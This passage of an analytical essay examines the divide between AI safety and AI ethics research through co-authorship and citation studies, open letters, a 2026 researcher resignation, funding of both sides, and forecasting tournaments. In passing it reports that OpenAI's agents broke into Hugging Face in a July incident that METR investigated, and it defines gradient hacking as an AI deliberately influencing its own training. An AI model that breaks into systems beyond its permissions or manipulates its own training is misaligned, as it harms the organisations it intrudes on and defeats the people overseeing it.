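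Roytburg and Miller compared their result with chance by shuffling the labels among the authors and, separately, by rewiring the links at random while keeping each author's number of co-authors. Both procedures produced homophily as high as 83.1% very rarely, if at all (p well below 0.01). This rules out a fluke, but in a network of thousands of people, even a mild preference for co-authors with the same label would give a low p-value. They don't report the average homophily in the shuffled and rewired networks, which would have shown how strong the preference is.

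Their other percentages make it possible to work this out. Of the collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors, and of those that involve an ethics author, 68.2% join two ethics authors. These figures match the 83.1% exactly if every collaboration counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. Counting both ends of each collaboration, about 55% are then safety authors and 45% ethics authors, the same split as among the pure authors. Random pairing would put about 51% of collaborations within one group, so r is about 0.66.

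That is probably too high, because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always have the same label. A pure safety author can't have written with a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other side. The cross-field collaborations in the count must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned to one side or the other. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it removes the connection between authors' labels and their papers.

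Their second network mostly avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own words. Of these links, 71.2% join papers with the same label, which Roytburg and Miller describe as a slightly weaker effect. The same calculation gives an expected share of 52% and an r of about 0.40, so the drop from the first network is larger than the raw percentages make it look. But this network gives a lot of weight to prolific people. Someone with twenty papers creates 190 links among them, and such people may cross between fields more often than their colleagues. For an ordinary researcher, the true value is probably between the two.

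It would also help to know r for two neighbouring specialities that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition. People mostly write papers with others who know the same methods. If vision and speech researchers were just as separate, hostility or politics would be much less necessary to explain the gap between safety and ethics.

### Distance and the people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate one author from another, where each step goes from a person to a co-author. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

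| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author connect within five steps, against 21.5% when they shuffle the field labels. But pairs of ethics authors connect even less often, at 15.0%, and the average for pairs within a field, 19.3%, is also below the shuffled figure. Shuffling probably assigns some of the labels to people who publish in both fields, who tend to have more papers and co-authors, and that would raise the figure for every kind of pair. The distances therefore show a tightly connected safety field and a scattered ethics field more clearly than they show a divide between the two.

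The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figures are still 52.9% and 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist however the authors were grouped. Many networks depend on a few people in this way. Removing 100 authors reduces the top 1%'s share of the paths to zero, but the same happens with shuffled labels. This is unsurprising, because 100 is more than twice the number of people in the top 1%.

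Another result supports their conclusion better. When they remove the best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rises from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and 90.7% after 400. The best-connected authors seem to work across the fields more than others do, and the fields would be more separate without them.

### Who cites whom

Co-authoring a paper usually takes months of work together, while citing one requires only knowing of it. Researchers in two fields could therefore learn a great deal from each other without writing together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citation a noisy signal of how readers received a work, and they accept that they measured social separation rather than a lack of influence. Citation also doesn't imply agreement, since anybody who wants to trace AI safety to eugenics has to cite AI safety writers.

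*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) describes citation analysis as linking papers when one cites another, which helps trace where ideas came from. Little published work of this kind covers safety and ethics. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts citations to 692 papers on AI bias by subject and country. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers and citations from universities and companies by topic. Neither measures how often safety and ethics papers cite each other.

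In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied the main AI ethics conference from the inside. They took its papers from 2018 to 2021, added the papers these cited or were cited by, and used an algorithm to group papers that cite one another heavily. They asked, among other things, whether the conference had influenced only an echo chamber. They found that it had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, but they did not examine AI safety separately.

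Their survey reveals more about politics. They emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The most common write-in answer was "socialist". If a tenth of the community were conservative or libertarian, a random sample of 54 would include none of them only about once in 300 tries. People chose whether to reply, so the true share of conservatives and libertarians could be higher than this suggests, but the conference clearly leans left. Laufer and colleagues, who all place themselves on the left too, wanted more political variety there.

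*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, posted March 2026, revised October) comes closest to counting citations between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model judge whether each one refers to the other field at all. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers do not. These shares have no baseline for comparison, and a paper on how robots cope with noisy data has no obvious reason to mention racial bias.

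The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it addresses the other field's positions and on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high gives four types of paper.

| Type | Addresses the other side's positions | Combines the concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 96% | 95% |
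| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side outright. One such ethics paper argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack, and another is Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers do this, far fewer than someone following the dispute through magazines and social media would expect. Most researchers in each field seem to do their own work and ignore the other side.

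The exact percentages deserve some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like r, corrects for chance. Agreement was initially 0.48 and 0.38 on the two questions. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own answers when they found its explanations persuasive. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. But a paper on robot control that never mentions ethics is easy to classify, so the finding that most papers are disengaged should hold even if a good many scores are wrong.

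### Forum posts and peer review

Where people publish also affects whom they cite. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. Posts on LessWrong get comments much sooner. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences. They said they were too busy, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and, in an example of homophily, they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

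Peer review has its own problems. Reviewers work unpaid on dense technical papers, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT, a practice one major conference has condemned. Machine learning researchers of every kind post preprints, papers released before any review. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Safety researchers therefore differ from the rest of the field mainly in using their own forums.

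Researchers in the field treat those posts as literature. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites several posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including one from a section for short, informal notes. It credits a LessWrong post from October 2019 with the "canonical coinage" of "gradient hacking", the idea that an AI might deliberately influence its own training. Someone who writes the first post on an idea can therefore collect citations for years without the post being peer reviewed.

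Outsiders are less likely to find such posts, or to trust them. Krueger has warned LessWrong's users that some established academics see them as overconfident and ill-informed. Network studies usually leave the posts out. Roytburg and Miller excluded even preprints, partly because nobody had reviewed them, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says the habit of posting quickly without review makes it hard to collect a representative sample. The people who publish only on forums probably include many of those most worried about extinction, and probably work with ethics researchers less than anyone. If so, the studies understate how separate that part of the safety community is from AI ethics.

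Interpretability research is an example of how this can go wrong. Language researchers at universities had worked on it for years when a second group, with close ties to Anthropic and the forums, began to publish on what it called "mechanistic" interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, collects the academics' complaints. One academic, Yonatan Belinkov, objected that a paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better methods of comparison. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

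The newcomers had failed to cite their academic predecessors, but they had energy and money, and many of the academics eventually began to call their own work "mechanistic" too. The two groups could quarrel without disagreeing about extinction, since they were studying much the same thing. People often fail to cite a paper because nobody they know reads it, so missing citations between safety and ethics are weak evidence that researchers in the two fields dislike each other.

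### Shared problems or a shared community

Roytburg and Miller want researchers from the two fields to work together. They propose joint conference tracks and workshops that would require technical and social scientists to co-author papers, along with tests that measure both safety and fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask only that the fields work on the problems they already share, and they deliberately do not propose merging the communities or their philosophies.

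They find many differences between ethics and safety papers. Only ethics papers discuss facial recognition or people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Safety papers contain almost all the discussion of attacks in which outsiders tamper with an agent's rewards, and of agents that repeatedly improve themselves. But the two fields share several concerns, which they approach differently.

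| Shared problem | Ethics researchers tend to ask | Safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can interpret | Can people understand and act on a decision? | Can developers monitor and control the model? |
| Poor benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do they reveal misuse or dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system technically reliable? |
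| Undocumented training data | Does it include stolen or abusive material? | What has the model memorised? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |

The two fields meet most directly over human values. About 10% of disengaged papers discuss how to train a model on people's preferences, and about 10% discuss moral reasoning. Among confrontational and bridging papers, the shares are between a quarter and two-fifths. Bridging papers typically discuss whose values a training method from safety should serve. Confrontational papers express doubt that anybody can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target. Extinction also comes up often, with about 44% of both kinds of paper discussing how to think about catastrophe. Hardly any cross-field work deals with the engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness,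 which means making a system hard to break or fool, though a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer work on joint problems partly because they think some of the disagreement is legitimate and that pressure to unite could produce a false consensus. They seem right. Two people can find the flaws in a benchmark together without agreeing about the moral importance of the distant future, and if they had to settle that question first, they might never get to the benchmark. But this approach doesn't address the distraction argument's main complaint, which concerns the problems that get attention and money first. They admit that they did not study funding and that it may be a main cause of the hostility.

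Some of the joint problems would be hard for either field to solve alone. For example, methods for removing abusive language from a model's output can bias the model against the marginalised groups that the abuse targets. Researchers need to measure both the abuse and the bias to see this trade-off. Rules for openly released models raise a similar conflict, because open release makes misuse easier but also stops a few companies from controlling who can use AI.

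The shared problem that appears least often in their collection is how multiple AI systems behave together. Safety researchers point out that a group of individually safe agents can still cause harm, and ethics researchers point out that agents built from the same components may all fail in the same way. Only six of the papers that engage with the other field discuss this problem.

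## How reputation is lent and attacked

Few people read the papers and forum posts in which researchers argue about AI risk. Most hear about it when well-known people sign a warning, or when someone else argues against listening to them.

### Three letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cites risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

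A week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Anybody could sign online, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories did not all fear the same thing. Gary Marcus signed, though he considers end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. Musk signed in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

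The institute also borrowed credibility through its footnotes. It cited both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who had warned about quite different harms. They objected within days, in a statement on the letter dated 31 March. Bender's University of Washington page lists that statement and an article from that August in which she and Alex Hanna ask people to focus on real harm instead of "End-of-Humanity Hype".

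In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy and gave no cause, date or probability. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) remarked that it did not even clarify what might become extinct.

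Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on AI extinction, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and several Chinese professors. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how little AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other, also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on LessWrong, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta's leadership had.

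In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing AI development. They feared that automated AI research might move too fast for humans to control. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow development and did not ask anyone to use them yet. Some reporters missed this. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

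| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | Anybody who wished | Scientists and public figures | Employees of AI companies |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Extinction | AI research that outruns human control |
| Remedy | A pause of at least six months | None | Preparation for a possible slowdown |

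Organisers usually have to compromise on a letter's wording to get more prominent signatories. Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 letter was about as explicit as it could be with the signatories it had. Nate Soares of MIRI considers it "softpedaling". He thinks the words "To realize AI's potential" make a deadly technology sound like something good that needs a little extra care. He prefers the phrase "address emerging risks", but suspects the public will take it to mean fixing agents that break out of secure systems, while the signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous and defends it. The ambiguity probably attracted signatures, but politicians reading the letter can't tell how frightened its signatories are.

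### What a signature shows

Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, a hundredth of Evan Hubinger's estimate, could still sincerely sign the extinction statement. With 8.2 billion people alive, that chance comes to an average of 8.2 million deaths, more than the confirmed toll of Covid-19.

The employees' comments on the 2026 letter differ at least as much. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Mowshowitz quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who writes that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball signed too, although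 he had published an essay explaining why he was not a "doomer".

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The other employees may have disagreed, not heard of the letter, or worried about their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the same day, includes 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134. They add to the total but lend the letter no reputation, because they haven't risked their own. A few of the named signatories work in sales or recruitment and may know little about the technology.

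Encode AI, one of the groups for which a fund associated with Tallinn had recommended grants, helped to organise the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees who signed were therefore not defying management. Signing was fairly safe for most of them, which makes it weaker evidence of strong conviction than a resignation would be.

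A reader who counts signatures can easily count the same reasoning many times. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks each expert is twice as likely to warn her if the danger is real. Five experts who worked it out independently should raise her odds to

(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9,

which is about 78%. If all five were persuaded by the same book and know nothing else, their warnings are worth only one doubling, and she should stop at about 18%. Most lists of signatories fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody prints on them how each person came to believe what they believe.

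The Center for AI Safety also wanted to create "common knowledge" that serious people were worried, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A professor who fears ridicule may keep quiet even if half her department secretly agrees with her. Once she sees Hinton's name she can speak, and her colleagues know that she has seen it. This explains why a single vague sentence could change the discussion so much without any new evidence about AI.

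### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He and Hubinger were among the more than 1,000 people who signed the July letter. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

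Coxon wrote that his colleagues in the industry "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade ends, and he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. In Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he says that many executives in fact use mild language with the press and admit their fear in private.

Coxon did not claim that the companies' safety work was fake. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a long Turkish translation of his posts, gives his explanation of why people who fear the technology still build it. He thought many people at OpenAI had never really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. Coxon considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was hopeful that American laboratories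 could agree on a pace, but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right, and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists other people who took the warning seriously, including the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball and Alex Berenson, a journalist popular on the right. It also gives Coxon's deadline as "within ten years"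 instead of "by the end of the decade", which matches Hubinger's deadline and is about six years later than Coxon's own.

By 25 September, Coxon's thread had 173 million views. Prospect's writer found this odd, since Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and MIRI had been saying similar things for years. Rank can't explain the attention, since Coxon is far less senior than OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for a coordinated slowdown on his blog only two days earlier, as RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports.

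Timing probably helped Coxon's claims get attention. He resigned on the day OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, and two weeks after investigators published their account of the Hugging Face break-in. A resignation also makes a better story than a blog post, because somebody has given something up. Coxon had chosen Anthropic that same year for its reputation for safety, so his disappointment was news. These circumstances explain the attention, but they don't make the claims more likely to be true than they were when Pachocki was making them.

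Some on the right offered a different explanation, that Coxon was a plant who meant to frighten lawmakers into regulating the industry. The Washington Post said there was little evidence for this. In *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, Ann Althouse (2026), a retired law professor, quotes the Post's report that Coxon denied working with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it. She noticed that Bernie Sanders and prominent Democrats had spread the posts very quickly, and she thought the denial left loopholes. Perhaps it did, but that isn't evidence that an organisation helped him. Even if one had, that would cast doubt on how spontaneous the publicity was, but Hubinger would still have confirmed what Coxon said about his colleagues.

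### What an insider is in a position to know

Bender objected to how journalists decided who counted as an expert, or "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", as Prospect quotes her. She says journalists uncritically believe people from the industry, both those who promise paradise and those who predict disaster, and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to count. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argues that the optimists and the pessimists tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are imminent and inevitable, and that its purpose is to sell the technology. Bender also has a commercial interest in this kind of attention, though a much smaller one than an AI company's, since the interview promoted the Spanish edition of her book *The AI Con*.

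Her complaint about expertise is partly right, because Coxon's job qualified him to make only some of his claims. He is an excellent witness to what his colleagues say in private, and few people outside those companies could be a better one. He should also know how fast models were improving in training. But his work on pretraining taught him little about whether a machine could build a pandemic virus, seize a power grid or outwit an army. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most insiders know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would soon do, but called his account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)".

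Insiders do know things that others don't. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The public therefore hears from a small and unusual sample of insiders, mostly people who have left, who are senior enough to speak freely, or whose employer approves of the message.

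Their interests are hard to correct for because critics disagree about the direction of the bias. A company that sounds dangerous may impress investors or invite regulators. Hubinger gains if people admire Anthropic's honesty and loses if customers decide that the company doesn't know what it is doing. His admission that there is no plan seems an odd way to promote a company that sells itself on safety, so I think it is more credible than his percentage, which nobody can check.

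### FTX and an old email

People who attack a reputation often start with the target's associates. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He had funded work on AI risk through the FTX Future Fund, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. Critics of the AI safety community have brought him up ever since.

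The collapse is good evidence that some leaders of the movement misjudged a rich friend. Soon afterwards, Tyler Cowen wrote that people close to the Future Fund had failed to see a threat to the fund's existence, so he doubted their ability to foresee threats to humanity's. This is a fair reason to put less weight on their forecasts, but not a very strong one, because professional investors with a great deal of money at stake also missed the fraud, and detecting a friend's fraud takes different skills from analysing a neural network. The collapse has no bearing on whether an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from more resources.

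In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent in 1996 to the extropians' mailing list, where he and Eliezer Yudkowsky used to argue. In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He repudiated the email, but critics were dissatisfied because he declined to say whether he thought genes contributed to differences between groups.

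The email is relevant to the argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that the ambition to build advanced AI goes back to eugenics, because it shows how one of the founders wrote about race and intelligence on the list where many of these ideas developed. It can't establish the whole ancestry, and the pause letter is evidence against that ancestry, since the Future of Life Institute named eugenics there as a dangerous technology that society had halted. The email also doesn't answer the argument in *Superintelligence*, which readers can follow without relying on Bostrom's word, and Bill Joy had reached a similar fear through different reasoning.

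A newer form of guilt by association ties people to a foreign power. In an essay that Shapira lists as "AI and the New McCarthyism", the journalist Robert Wright has written about lobbyists who portray Sanders, Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. Even if China would benefit from an American slowdown, that would not show whether the technology is safe.

### Doomers, deniers and the end of the world

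The word "doomer" is used for both Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on developing advanced AI, and Hubinger, who works at a company that develops it. People who hear the word learn which side the speaker is on, but not what the target believes. Calling the AI safety community a cult is at least a factual claim, since a researcher could check whether the community isolates its members, obeys a leader and punishes people who leave. There is some evidence of isolation and deference, but also evidence that members openly disagree about almost everything except that the danger is real.

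Supporters of the warnings use loaded words too. Futrelle's essay in The Nation appeared under a headline about "AI Risk Deniers". "Denier" suggests someone who rejects settled science, as with climate change, but nobody has measured the chance of extinction from AI the way scientists have measured ocean temperatures. Althouse dislikes seeing AI turn into a fight between left and right, and says it reminds her of climate change as well.

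The parallels with apocalyptic religion that Maciej Cegłowski listed in 2016 are real, including a coming judgment, a saved future and a small group that understands the signs. Bender's point that optimists and pessimists share one story fits these parallels, since a religion with a heaven usually has a hell too. Talking Points Memo notes that insiders present themselves by their estimates, as "under 10%" or "over 10%" people, which does resemble a congregation grouping itself by belief.

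Critics often add that such prophecies always fail. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) observes that the Doomsday Clock, on which scientists show how close they think humanity is to catastrophe, has never reached midnight since its creation in 1947. But nobody would survive a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failed predictions whether the danger had been tiny or considerable. That record can therefore rule out only very high risks. Near misses are more informative, and there have been several with nuclear weapons.

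Prophets and forecasters also differ in how they treat evidence. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 because of a calculation from the Book of Daniel, which no experiment could have changed. People who fear AI sometimes do change their numbers. Mowshowitz reports that after the July letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-writer of "AI 2027", published new probabilities that were substantially more hopeful about how humanity would choose. He calls them guesses, and he was revising his view of politics more than of machines, but he said publicly what had changed his mind. Someone who fears AI but gives neither a date nor any observation that would lower her estimate deserves the religious comparison much more.

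### Who pays for the argument

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston studied the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, picked out dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. All nine rose sharply after 8 September.

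Johnston found that many of the loudest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules. The White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry, and some from the left.

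Johnston founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, so he has a side in this dispute. He chose accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from people with money at stake. A sudden rise in posts after a famous resignation could mean that someone coordinated them, or just that people were arguing about the same news. He admits that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and concludes that the accusation of paid influence applies to both sides.

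The sums below come from donors, recipients or news reports. They are not directly comparable, because Coefficient Giving mostly pays for research and training, while Leading the Future exists to influence elections.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million committed in 2025 |
| A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn | Encode AI, the AI Policy Institute and the AI Futures Project | More than $4.1 million recommended in 2025 |
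| Anthropic | Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million announced in February 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million promised at its launch in August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Leading the Future | $25 million, with a second $25 million withdrawn |

Brockman's gifts are part of Leading the Future's total. Shapira's listing refers to a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of the second gift in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had endorsed its employees' letter in July, while Brockman, its president, was a major donor to a fund on the other side. Critics who describe what "the companies" want should therefore name the company, and sometimes the executive.

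Outsiders can check some of these payments more easily than others. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Coefficient Giving publishes its totals. Johnston calls Alliance for the Future, another group in his account, a "dark-money" organisation, meaning the public doesn't learn who its donors are. Science and Culture Today quotes Marcus's guess that the "doomers" have received close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. He gives no source in the quoted passage, but the guess is not far-fetched, since Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone total $519 million.

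A payment matters most if it changed what somebody said. Tallinn gives to people who already fear AI, and Andreessen Horowitz gives to people who already dislike regulation, so each donor may only be helping to spread opinions the recipients already held. Comparing what a group said before and after its first grant would help show whether the money changed its view. A group that reversed its position after receiving money would deserve much more suspicion than one that had held the same view for ten years.

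### When motives matter

A speaker's motives matter to the extent that listeners have to take his word. The claims people made in September 2026 vary widely in how much they depend on that trust.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | How much do motives matter? |
|---|---|---|
| People at AI companies fear extinction in private | Only by asking other insiders | A great deal |
| The risk is above 10% within a decade | No | A great deal |
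| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes, from the victim's account and the agents' messages | Very little |
| Most goals give a system reasons to seek power | Yes, by examining the argument | Not at all |

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a legitimate argument of this kind in the New York Times. Singal quotes his claim that the apocalyptic talk of some AI leaders reflects "how Rationalists always think about A.I." rather than secret evidence. If they would have talked this way regardless, outsiders learn nothing new from their tone. Singal treats the column as an example of dismissing people for being odd, which seems a little unfair to this part of it. He objects more convincingly to Newport's subsequent contrast between the rationalists and calmer figures such as Jensen Huang. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so his calm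 should be discounted too.

Arguments about who benefits can also lead a writer to misread a proposal. Science and Culture Today belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design. It warns that Bill Gates's plan for AI would give Silicon Valley the powers of government, yet it quotes Gates as saying that elected officials, teachers, health workers and local leaders should decide, not the AI companies. The quotation doesn't support the charge, though his plan may be impractical.

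Even when others can check the evidence, suspicion of a source's motives has one proper use, which is to prompt questions about what the source has withheld. A drug company can run an honest trial and publish it, but leave three disappointing ones unpublished. The company's profits don't refute the published trial, but they are a good reason to ask about unpublished ones. OpenAI let METR study the July break-in but, according to Singal, severely restricted what METR's investigators could examine. The messages they did see are genuine whatever anyone's motives were, though OpenAI's interest in its own reputation is a reason to want to see the rest.

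## Why debate rarely closes the gap and what has changed minds

When people argue about AI risk in public, each side has an audience to please. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tested whether people's views converge when they argue in private, at length and for pay. By the end of its most intensive study, the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, but their typical estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

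### The persuasion tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting world events unusually well a year or two ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says policy debates assume the risks are big enough to matter, but people hardly ever state the belief they start from. He wanted both groups to write theirs down.

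By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every danger they assessed, but the difference was largest for AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

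Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. By contrast, Peter McCluskey, who took part, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought AI was hype, and he wasn't ready to answer them.

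By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Some of these questions were about four AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
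| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

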